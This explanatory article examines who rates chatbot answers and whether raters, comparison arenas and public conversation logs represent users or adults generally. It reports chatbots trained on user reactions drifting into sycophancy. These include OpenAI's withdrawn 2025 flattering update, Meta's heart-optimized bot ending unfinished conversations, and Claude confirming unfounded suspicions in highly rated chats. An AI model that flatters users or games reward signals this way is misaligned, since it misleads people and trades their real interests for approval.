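# Who gives feedback to chatbots, and whom they represent

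## How chatbot feedback is collected and what representative means

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. This training does not teach a model which of several fluent answers people would prefer, such as a short or a long one, or a blunt or a soothing one. Developers therefore collect human judgments of answers, which they use to train models and to choose between finished ones. A rater is anyone whose judgment is collected, whether by tapping a button, voting on a website or doing a paid task.

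Most chatbot users leave no rating, and many people affected by chatbots do not use them. It therefore matters who the raters are and whether other people would have preferred different answers.

### Three channels

The most familiar way to give feedback is the rating button, a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or emoji that a user can attach to an answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the whole conversation around a rated answer, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores such conversations for up to five years and removes the user's ID before using them, according to *Is my data used for model training?* When a Gemini user who has turned off activity saving sends feedback, Google also collects the user's last 24 hours of chats, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. It keeps reviewed feedback for up to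 three years, disconnected from the user's account. These records contain much more about the conversation than about the user. They may include language, device type and rough location, but users aren't asked their age or education before they rate an answer.

A comparison arena is a public website where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which university researchers opened in April 2023 and a company called Arena now runs. A visitor types any prompt, reads the two answers side by side, and then votes for the left one, the right one, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the contents of the public vote log: the two models, the vote, the time, the language and length of the conversation, some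 tags for the type of prompt, and a scrambled code that stands for the voter's network address. The log does not include the voter's age, sex, country or education. The code identifies individual voters only roughly, since an office behind one connection can look like a single voter and someone with a phone and a laptop can look like two. Arena may hold more data than it publishes, because its *Privacy Policy* lists age and country of residence among the data it may collect.

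Users who give a thumbs-down judge an answer against a standard they have in mind, while users choosing between two visible answers need no such standard. Chen and colleagues could compare the two kinds of judgment because people voting between two answers could also choose "both are bad", which is an absolute verdict. Between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose among both returning voters and newcomers. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. A rise in thumbs-down from one year to the next may therefore reflect higher expectations rather than a worse product.

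Recruited raters are invited to take part, usually for pay, and researchers can ask them who they are. For PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 1,500 people from 75 countries first completed a survey about their background, values and use of chatbots. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, explains that they then wrote their own prompts and rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". By contrast, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial rating at Meta, where trained annotators read a conversation and then answer set questions about the last reply, pick the more engaging of two replies, or rewrite a poor one to follow the company's guidelines. Such annotators are attentive, but the developer chooses both the annotators and the questions.

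The channels overlap a little. Chatbot products sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints one such pair from ChatGPT, and the two answers are so similar in content that a preference between them carries little information.

### How judgments reach a model

Developers usually use raters' judgments to train a chatbot through a reward model, a second program that learns from a large set of rated answers to score the kinds raters preferred more highly. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model thus stands in for the raters on any number of questions they never saw.

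At Meta, Nie and colleagues built the main reward model from annotators' choices and gave users' reactions a supporting role, because they found the reactions noisy even after heavy filtering. Another Meta team, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), argued in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* for relying more on users' reactions. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would receive a heart emoji, and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its tone became noticeably bubblier and its helpfulness score fell. Too much of this training also produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts but don't make replies more helpful.

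Arena votes determine the rankings on a public leaderboard that developers watch closely, and Arena's *How It Works* says the company passes some of the feedback to model developers. Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names, so the votes can influence which version they release to the public.

### From votes to a score

To turn many two-way votes into one score per model, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If models a and b have scores Ra and Rb, then

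P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + 10^(-(Ra-Rb)/400))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two models' scores. With no gap, each model wins half the time. With a gap of 50 points, the exponent is -0.125, 10 to that power is about 0.75, and 1/1.75 gives the higher-scoring model about 57% of the votes. A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) writes the formula with natural logarithms and without the 400, which changes only the units. Reward models often use the same formula, but they score single answers instead of whole models.

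The formula counts every vote equally, so people who vote more often have more influence. Suppose one enthusiast votes for model a 60 times, while 40 other visitors vote once each, all for model b. Model a takes 60% of the votes and leads by about 70 points, although 40 of the 41 voters preferred b. A single score also hides disagreement. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) criticizes rankings of this type for assuming that users share the same preferences. If half the voters always choose a and the other half always choose b, the two models tie, even though no voter considers them equal.

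### What makes a sample representative

Any claim about what people prefer has a target population, the group the claim is about, such as a product's users or a country's adults. The standard way to learn about such a group from a few of its members is probability sampling. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) defines this as selection in which every member has a known, nonzero chance of entering the sample. Rating buttons and comparison arenas rely instead on self-selection, meaning that people decide for themselves whether to take part. Those who do may differ from everyone else in ways that nobody has measured.

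Recruiting participants reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Survey firms often use opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer questions for rewards. A firm can fill quotas for age and sex from such a panel, but Bailey and Brick point out that the panel itself is still self-selected. According to Research Live's *AAPOR sounds note of caution over non-probability online panels*, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US body of pollsters, advised researchers to avoid claims of "representativeness" for these panels.

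*Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013) repeats a remark by the statistician Leslie Kish that "representation" lacks a precise meaning. A workable definition is that a sample is representative if its answers match, within a stated error, those that the whole target population would give. People often use the word in a weaker sense, to mean that the sample has the same mix of men and women, or of young and old, as the population.

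- Population: 50 women and 50 men; 30 of the women and 30 of the men prefer the shorter answer (60%).
- Raters: 5 women and 5 men; 1 of the women and 1 of the men prefer the shorter answer (20%).

Raters can match the population exactly on sex and still have the opposite preference. If most people prefer short answers but those who like long ones are more likely to rate, most of the ratings can favor long answers. Matching on age and education as well would help only to the extent that those traits are related to taste in answers. A sample that doesn't match the population can still give the right result if the population largely agrees on the matter.

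Statisticians have long known that a sample can match the population on some characteristics and still differ on others. Baker and colleagues recall that in 1934 Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern survey sampling, examined an Italian sample that had been chosen to match the whole country on seven averages. It matched well on those seven but often poorly on other characteristics. In 1948 the three leading American pollsters all used quotas and predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. A later review noted, among other possible causes, that interviewers had filled their quotas with somewhat more educated and better-off people.

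A larger sample does not solve the problem either. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received 2.3 million ballots in its straw poll and predicted the wrong president, while George Gallup's far more controlled poll predicted the right one. Votes on chatbots can be misread in the same way. Arena's *FAQ* says, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." More votes do make the scores steadier, but if they come from the same sort of visitor as before, the scores only become a more precise measure of that sort of visitor's preferences.

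### From a country's adults to the judgments that count

Five things decide how much a group of people contributes to the final result: how many adults it has, how many of them use chatbots, how many of those users ever rate, how many ratings each rater gives, and how much weight each rating gets. The effects multiply. A group's influence is proportional to

N × u × r × k × w

where N is the number of adults in the group, u the share who use a chatbot, r the share of users who ever rate, k the average number of ratings per rater and w the weight of a rating. Take two groups of equal size, and suppose that members of one are 1.5 times as likely to use a chatbot, users in it are twice as likely to rate, and its raters give three times as many ratings. None of these differences is extreme. Together they come to a factor of nine, and the more active group supplies 90% of the judgments.

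A claim about preferences can cause problems if it doesn't specify whose preferences it describes. A company tuning its product may care only about its own customers, whereas a claim about "human preferences" covers far more people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) sets out the mathematics of reward models for a specified set of users and concludes that the trained model reflects that population's preferences. This conclusion holds only if the comparisons come from that population, because data from a different group would produce a model of that group's preferences instead.

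Adults who do not use chatbots cannot rate them, an omission that survey researchers call coverage error. It does not affect claims about chatbot users, but it can distort claims about a country's adults, particularly if some people avoid chatbots because they dislike the answers.

Whether users rate an answer may depend on its quality, which is what the ratings are supposed to measure. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes people who respond because an answer delighted them or, far more often, because something broke. It cites one deployed system where the raw feedback implied that 34% of answers were good, while the estimated true figure was 83%. If unequal rating rates alone produced that gap, users must have been nine to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. Reactions can also skew positive. Han and colleagues found that users often gave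 a heart to end a conversation warmly, and seldom gave one to a refusal, even a proper one.

The number of ratings per person varies widely between sources. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 243,000 votes from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, though users can vote as often as they like. Chiang and colleagues compare it with an early Anthropic dataset in which 143 people account for nearly 339,000 conversations, an average of more than 2,300 each. The habits of a few people could therefore noticeably affect that dataset as a whole.

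Finally, the developer or the site decides how much weight feedback gets. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains that the site shows some pairs of models more often than others and corrects its scores for this. The correction does not adjust for the mix of voters, since weighting groups of people is a separate technique. In training, the choice of weights can change how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT for which the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company sided with the users, released the update, and began withdrawing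 it within days.

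## Who uses chatbots and who appears in public conversation logs

Surveys can show which adults use chatbots, and therefore who could rate them, because they also reach non-users. Their results depend on what people remember and report. Developers can count what their users do, but they choose which figures to publish. Outsiders who want to read conversations rely on conversation logs, which are published collections of real exchanges between users and chatbots. The best-known logs come from free research websites, whose visitors differ from ChatGPT's users in several ways.

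### Adults who use chatbots and adults who don't

About half of American adults use a chatbot. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 51% used none. *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가* (Lee, 2026) relays Pew's breakdown of non-users by age and ethnicity. Non-users made up 34% of adults under 30, 58% of those aged 50 to 64 and 77% of those aged 65 or over. They made up between 50% and 54% of white, Black and Hispanic adults, compared with 29% of Asian adults, whom Pew interviewed only in English. Pew gave no breakdown by education or income in this analysis.

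About 66% of Americans under 30 use a chatbot, compared with only 23% of those aged 65 or over, so younger people are overrepresented among possible raters. Even if every user rated equally often, a thousand Americans under 30 would supply almost three times as many ratings as a thousand aged 65 or over.

The age gap has changed quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these percentages of US adults who say they use ChatGPT:

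| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18 | 33 | 21 | 13 | 4 |
| 2024 | 23 | 43 | 27 | 17 | 6 |
| 2025 | 34 | 58 | 41 | 25 | 10 |
| 2026 | 44 | 61 | 55 | 37 | 19 |

The youngest adults were eight times as likely as the oldest to use ChatGPT in 2023 and about three times as likely in 2026, but the gap in percentage points grew from 29 to 42. Pew changed the question in 2026, so a small change such as the rise from 58% to 61% may not be real. The 14-point rise among people aged 30 to 49 is harder to attribute to the new question.

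Lee reports that 67% of the remaining non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot within a year, and that 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason. Others stay away because they worry about privacy or mistrust the answers, according to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026). Those who mistrust the answers have strong views about them, while people who have no use for a chatbot may not.

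Some non-users would like to take part but cannot. Lee presents the American figures alongside a South Korean government survey of 50,750 people aged three and over, in which 55.5% had not used generative AI. Half of these non-users said they had no interest or need, but about a quarter of non-users aged 60 and over said they did not know how to use it. The two national totals aren't comparable because the Korean survey includes children, but the Korean answers suggest that age gaps reflect differences in skill as well as interest.

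The user base also differs from one chatbot to the next, so a description of ChatGPT's users may be a poor guide to the users of smaller products. In Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, but only 49% of adults use any chatbot, so the average user has used more than two. Someone who uses several chatbots can leave ratings with several companies.

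### ChatGPT's users in OpenAI's own records

The fullest account of one chatbot's users comes from its developer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. OpenAI's economists wrote the paper with David Deming, a Harvard economist, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organization, published it as a working paper. It estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at that time, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. It has since passed a billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, though most of the world's adults still do not use it.

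OpenAI now updates many of the paper's figures through a series of data releases called OpenAI Signals. The October 2026 release, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the free plan and the paid plans for individuals. It leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that the data probably understate business and technical use.

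Chatterji and colleagues took a random sample of conversations and then one random message from each. For Signals, OpenAI samples messages directly, at a rate of 100,000 a month, according to its *Download data and methodology*. A conversation with nine messages is therefore nine times as likely to contribute to Signals as a conversation with one, while the two are equally likely to contribute to the paper's sample. People who hold long conversations count for more in Signals, so a small difference between the two sources can come from the sampling alone.

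In both cases, a language model sorts the messages by topic so that no researcher has to read them. The researchers checked the model's labels against human labels on conversations from WildChat, a public log whose users agreed to share their chats. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it tests the labels on messages from a different group of people from those in the study. If WildChat's users write about different things, the error rate on ChatGPT's own traffic could be higher or lower.

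#### Gender

OpenAI doesn't ask users their gender, so the researchers compared first names with lists that record how often each name belongs to a man or a woman, such as the US Social Security Administration's annual ranking of baby names (Harvard Gazette, 2025). Among weekly users whose names the lists could classify, roughly 80% had typically masculine names in early 2023. The share with typically feminine names was 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025.

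Users with typically feminine names still made up more than half of the classifiable users in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). The gender balance varies widely between countries. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users with feminine names sent well over half of the classifiable messages in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while users with masculine names had their largest majorities in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. A balanced global total can therefore include countries where few of the users, and probably few of the raters, are women.

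OpenAI counts a name in Signals only if more than 95% of people with that name share one gender, so its estimates leave out people with names such as Kim or Robin. It also omits a country from the comparison if at least half of the country's active users have names it can't classify.

#### Age

Chatterji and colleagues found that users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages from adults who had told ChatGPT their age. This share could reflect the size of the group, how often its members write, or both. OpenAI leaves users under 18 out of these statistics, so the true share of messages from young people is higher if teenagers are at all active.

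People under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of 2026, but older users' share is growing slowly. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the share from people over 35 was 5% higher in the middle of the year than twelve months earlier, and in France and Czechia it had risen by more than ten percentage points. In India, by contrast, people under 30 sent 80% of messages, according to Mehta's *OpenAI says 18 to 24-year-olds account for nearly 50% of ChatGPT usage* (2026).

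#### Country and language

By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the countries with the lowest incomes as in those with the highest. The June 2026 data also show that, since July 2023, the number of weekly users has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy.

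Growth rates like these are easy to misread because they are measured from a low base. A poor country that goes from one user per hundred adults to four has grown its user base by 300%, while a rich country that goes from 30 to 45 has grown its user base by only 50% but added five times as many users per adult. OpenAI's rankings of countries by messages per person are similarly limited, because they don't show how far a country is behind the leaders. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd, Tanzania from 102nd to 96th, and Japan from 43rd to 35th.

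More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these. None of the public conversation logs has a similar mix of languages.

Few outsiders can check these figures because the underlying conversations are private. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, also draws on conversations that its researchers could not release, in this case with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The study repeats its analysis on WildChat so that others can examine it.

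### The two large public logs

The team behind Chatbot Arena collected *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) from a free website it ran, where visitors could talk to one model, compare two unnamed models, or choose two models to compare. The log contains conversations from all three. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected *WildChat* through two free chat services that they built on OpenAI's models and placed on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and try out AI models. Neither project required visitors to open an account.

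| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Models | 25, mostly open ones | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Network addresses | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| English share of exchanges | 78% | 53% |
| Next languages | Portuguese, Russian, Chinese, Spanish | Chinese (13%), Russian (12%), French (3%), Spanish (3%) |
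| Leading countries | Not published | US (22%), Russia (16%), China (10%), Hong Kong (5%) |

Visitors to the LMSYS site consented by accepting its terms of use. WildChat's visitors had to accept an agreement about the collection, use and sharing of their data, and then confirm a second message, before they could type anything. They were thus more likely than LMSYS users to notice that strangers might read their chats. Telling users this clearly is good research practice, but it also gives people with confidential work or private troubles a reason to go elsewhere.

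Neither team asked users who they were. Zheng and colleagues used a program to guess the language of each conversation, and released that label without any location. Zhao and colleagues guessed the language of each exchange and used a commercial database to look up the country, and sometimes the state, of each network address. They scrambled the addresses before publication. The lookup can give the wrong location when people use a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another place. In WildChat, 13% of the exchanges are in Chinese, but only 10% of the addresses were traced to China. Chinese speakers who live abroad and users in China who connected through other countries may partly explain the difference.

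The number of languages found in a log depends on how they are counted. Zheng and colleagues found 154 in their log. Zhao and colleagues counted only languages that appeared in more than 100 prompts, and found 65 in that same log and 68 in their own.

The "users" in both logs are network addresses, which only roughly match people. Each log averages about five conversations per address, but some addresses may be far busier. In a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, or nearly 220 each. The remaining 1.83 million addresses averaged 1.4. The paper also found enormous spikes in daily traffic late in the period, and much of that traffic was apparently not conversation, so it used only conversations from before September 2024. It treats its results about individual WildChat users with caution.

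Researchers still tend to favor WildChat when they want to follow people over time. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) chooses it over LMSYS-Chat-1M because it includes locations and scrambled IP addresses, while the older log has little information beyond the text. That is a reasonable choice for studying how a conversation unfolds, but a country and a scrambled address are little help in studying who uses chatbots. Neither log records age, gender, education or occupation.

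### Coding, fiction and everyday questions

The topics people discuss are the clearest sign that the logs attract unusual users. Zheng and colleagues used a program to sort the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters of similar text, and GPT-4 summarized the typical prompts in each cluster. The researchers concluded that most questions were about coding and software, which made up five of the clusters. Three others contained unsafe topics. In ChatGPT's consumer traffic, by contrast, programming accounted for about 4.2% of the sampled chats, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

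Some of this difference comes from the method. Before sorting the prompts, Zheng and colleagues discarded any shorter than 32 characters, which would remove a question like "What is the capital of Peru?" They also found many near-identical prompts in two clusters, probably sent in batches by scripts, and warned that their chart might not match real-world topics. Their software clusters may also be broader than OpenAI's programming category. Still, the gap is very large. For a topic with 4.2% of ordinary traffic to fill half of a log, conversations about it would have to be about 23 times as likely as others to end up there.

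WildChat is much closer to ChatGPT on coding and much further away on writing. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of 1,000 conversations and found that 61.9% were "assisting or creative writing", 6.7% coding, 6.3% factual information and 6.1% mathematical reasoning. The coding figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points in either direction, so WildChat probably contains somewhat more coding than ChatGPT's consumer traffic, if the two categories mean the same thing.

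*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that practical guidance made up 28.3% of conversations in ChatGPT's own traffic, writing 28.1% and information-seeking 21.3%. OpenAI's writing category includes editing, translation, summaries and emails as well as fiction, but its share is less than half that of writing in WildChat. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, helps explain the difference. It shows a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations in which people ask for prompts to paste into Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M instead has a cluster of chemistry questions and a less creative style overall. The two sites attracted different users, although both were free research sites whose logs begin in the same month.

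The 4.2% figure for programming excludes company accounts, where many programmers work, and coding has since moved partly to specialized tools such as Codex. There is no exact update in Signals, which groups programming with data analysis and mathematical calculation under "technical help". The mix of uses can change quickly, though. In the Signals data, messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026. Both public logs date largely from 2023, when models were far weaker and people had fewer reasons to use them.

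Zhao and colleagues argue that WildChat covers a wide range of requests. They trained copies of a small language model on different collections of conversations and tested how well each copy could predict the prompts in the others. On two of the other collections, the copy trained on WildChat did better than every copy except the one trained on that collection itself. This is fair evidence of range, but a log can contain every kind of request and still be a poor guide to how often people make each kind.

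Some later work overlooks this difference. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as capturing "the full range of how people actually use AI". The study removed sexual and adversarial conversations, along with those that ended in an immediate refusal, and then sampled 100,000 of the remaining English ones. This filtering makes the sample look more like ordinary use, but the sample still leaves out people who never visited the WildChat site.

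### Why free research sites attract unusual visitors

People first have to find such a site, and Hugging Face is familiar to programmers and researchers but not to most people who use ChatGPT for recipes or homework. The LMSYS team also encouraged visits by making a game of comparing models and regularly publishing a leaderboard, which appeals mainly to people who care which model is ahead. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most of their users were "LLM hobbyists and researchers" (LLM: large language model) and that results from their log may not hold for other groups.

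The site also differed from an ordinary product in the models it offered. Nearly half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 491,000, were with one version of Vicuna, an open model that was the site's default. Only 7,304 were with GPT-4. Vicuna would have appealed more to someone curious about open models than to someone who wanted help with a cover letter. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of hostility toward chatbots, treats the log's conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. It finds that adversarial and explicit prompts are concentrated near the start.

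WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, which ChatGPT reserved for paying subscribers at the time. After January 2024, when both of WildChat's services were running, more of its conversations used GPT-4 than GPT-3.5. Free access mattered even more in countries where OpenAI does not operate, such as Russia and China, which together accounted for just over a quarter of WildChat's IP addresses. This explains much of the difference in languages between WildChat and ChatGPT. After English, the most common languages are Chinese and Russian in WildChat, and Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic on ChatGPT.

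Anonymity also attracted people who wanted sexual content. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as harmful or explicit, and 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual. One text that people paste in to make a chatbot write erotica appears 3,903 times in WildChat, but only 211 users sent it, an average of more than 18 times each.

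Logs of chats that people chose to share have the opposite slant. In ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users posted themselves, the same software flagged only 0.16% of user messages, presumably because few people publish their embarrassing chats. Posting also changes the mix of languages, as 92% of ShareGPT is in English. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) categorized the uses of chatbots in screenshots that people had posted on Twitter in 14 languages, then applied the same categories to WildChat. Speakers of the same language appeared to use chatbots differently in the two sources. The researchers attribute this to how the data was collected, since people post screenshots they think are worth sharing, while WildChat users give up privacy for free access.

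Public conversation logs are good evidence that people make certain requests, and they are useful for studying how conversations go wrong. Despite their size, they are weak evidence of how common a request is or who makes it.

### Users and raters

OpenAI's figures cover a far broader group than the public logs do, but they count messages and users, not ratings. The logs don't include ratings either. Zheng and colleagues released LMSYS-Chat-1M without any of the votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena had cast, and WildChat contains only conversations.

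OpenAI's usage figures don't cover everyone who can influence its models through ratings. Signals excludes users who have opted out of having their chats used for training, but OpenAI may still train on a conversation that one of them rates.

The age mix of people who rate chatbot answers could differ considerably from that of users. People aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of adult messages in 2025. They would supply about 30% of the ratings if they were half as likely as older users to rate an answer, and 63% if they were twice as likely. The usage data are compatible with either figure.

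## Who presses the rating buttons

Chatbot users rate very few of the answers they receive. Meta and Google have each published a feedback rate for one product, and in both cases users reacted to fewer than 1% of replies. The users who do react can still influence how a chatbot behaves toward everyone else.

### How rarely people press them

In the data Han and colleagues used, about 0.1% of replies from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, received a heart. At that rate, someone who gets ten replies a day would give one heart every hundred days. Users had to press and hold a reply to react to it, and some may never have discovered this.

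The hearts clustered in conversations about emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing. Such clustering can give a minor use of a chatbot a large share of the feedback. If companionship chats made up 5% of messages and received hearts at ten times the rate of other chats, they would supply about a third of all hearts.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use at work. Each reply has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Over nine weeks in the spring of 2025, 372 developers sent the assistant about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 replies (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). The researchers drew the 372 at random from people with more than ten requests, roughly the more active half of users, so the rate among all users may differ.

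These are shares of messages and conversations, not of people. For Google, the ratings in 120 conversations came from at most 120 people, so at least two-thirds of the developers rated nothing in nine weeks, though developers sent an average of 97 messages each. Meta's figure doesn't allow a similar estimate, since a thousand hearts could come from a thousand users or from fifty.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

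Meta's experiment shows what can happen when a developer trains on such rare reactions. To choose which reaction to use, Han and colleagues first checked whether people who gave hearts, thumbs-up or thumbs-down on their first day were still using the chatbot in their second week. When the share of replies that a person hearted was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

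The team took this as a sign that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction. The effect is small, because 8% higher odds would raise a user's chance of returning from 50% to about 52%. People who already like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to return. The comparison also can't show whether hearts reflect the tastes of satisfied users who never give any.

The team labeled each of the million replies in the reward model's training data 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 replies with hearts, so they included 100,000.

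Under this labeling, a missing reaction counts the same as dislike. If someone follows a recipe, enjoys the meal and never comments, the reply with the recipe gets a 0, just like a reply that annoyed its reader. All the positive examples came from people who give hearts.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the team considered it useful mainly for improving tone and style.

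Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The team randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
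| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain amounts to only about 280 more hearts per million replies. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, which is about 20,800 more replies per million, or about 74 for every extra heart.

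The goodbyes arose because people who gave hearts often did so to close a conversation. Replies with "bye" in the training data were therefore twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. The reward model learned this link, and the chatbot began to end conversations that users had not finished. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got another farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

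The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million for the moderate version, and from 187 to 374 for the aggressive one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but a few enthusiastic users can give many hearts each, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people already tended to give them. But a small minority's habits had changed the chatbot for everyone in the aggressive group, so even someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet got the more cheerful tone and frequent goodbyes. Some users who don't give hearts may well have liked the change, but counting hearts doesn't measure their opinions.

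### Which conversations get a thumbs-up

Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude give a broader view because they include both thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 564,000 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. They sampled almost the same number for each full month, so their totals can't show whether rating became more common.

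Most of the ratings were positive, and the share of thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. This is hard to reconcile with the common view, which *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* adopts, that people mostly rate when something goes wrong. But if few users were dissatisfied, most ratings could be positive even if those users were more likely to rate than satisfied ones.

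The share of thumbs-up is therefore a poor measure of how many users are satisfied. Suppose 80% of ratings are thumbs-up. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones, about 89% of answers satisfied the user. If satisfied users are twice as likely to rate, the figure is about 67%. Similarly, the eight-point rise on Claude could mean that the answers improved, that different people began to rate, or both.

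The researchers were mainly interested in conversations that might lead users to believe false things, adopt moral judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. They used a language model to search the rated conversations for signs of these risks. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. These included conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's unfounded suspicions or wrote personal messages for the user to send. OpenAI had earlier faced a similar problem with a flattering ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025.

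Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice and said in the same conversation that they regretted it. But users who had come to believe something false gave more thumbs-up than average, presumably because they hadn't noticed the error. Ratings record what users think at the time, so they miss most regrets that come days later.

Risky conversations also became more common among the rated ones, though they stayed below 10%. Over the same period, the share about software development fell and the share about personal topics rose. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer failures to report, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of those rated. They say it is also possible that more vulnerable people began to rate, or that users became more willing to confide in Claude. The ratings don't show which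 of these happened, and the researchers warn against treating rated conversations as typical of Claude's traffic.

### Why some people rate and others don't

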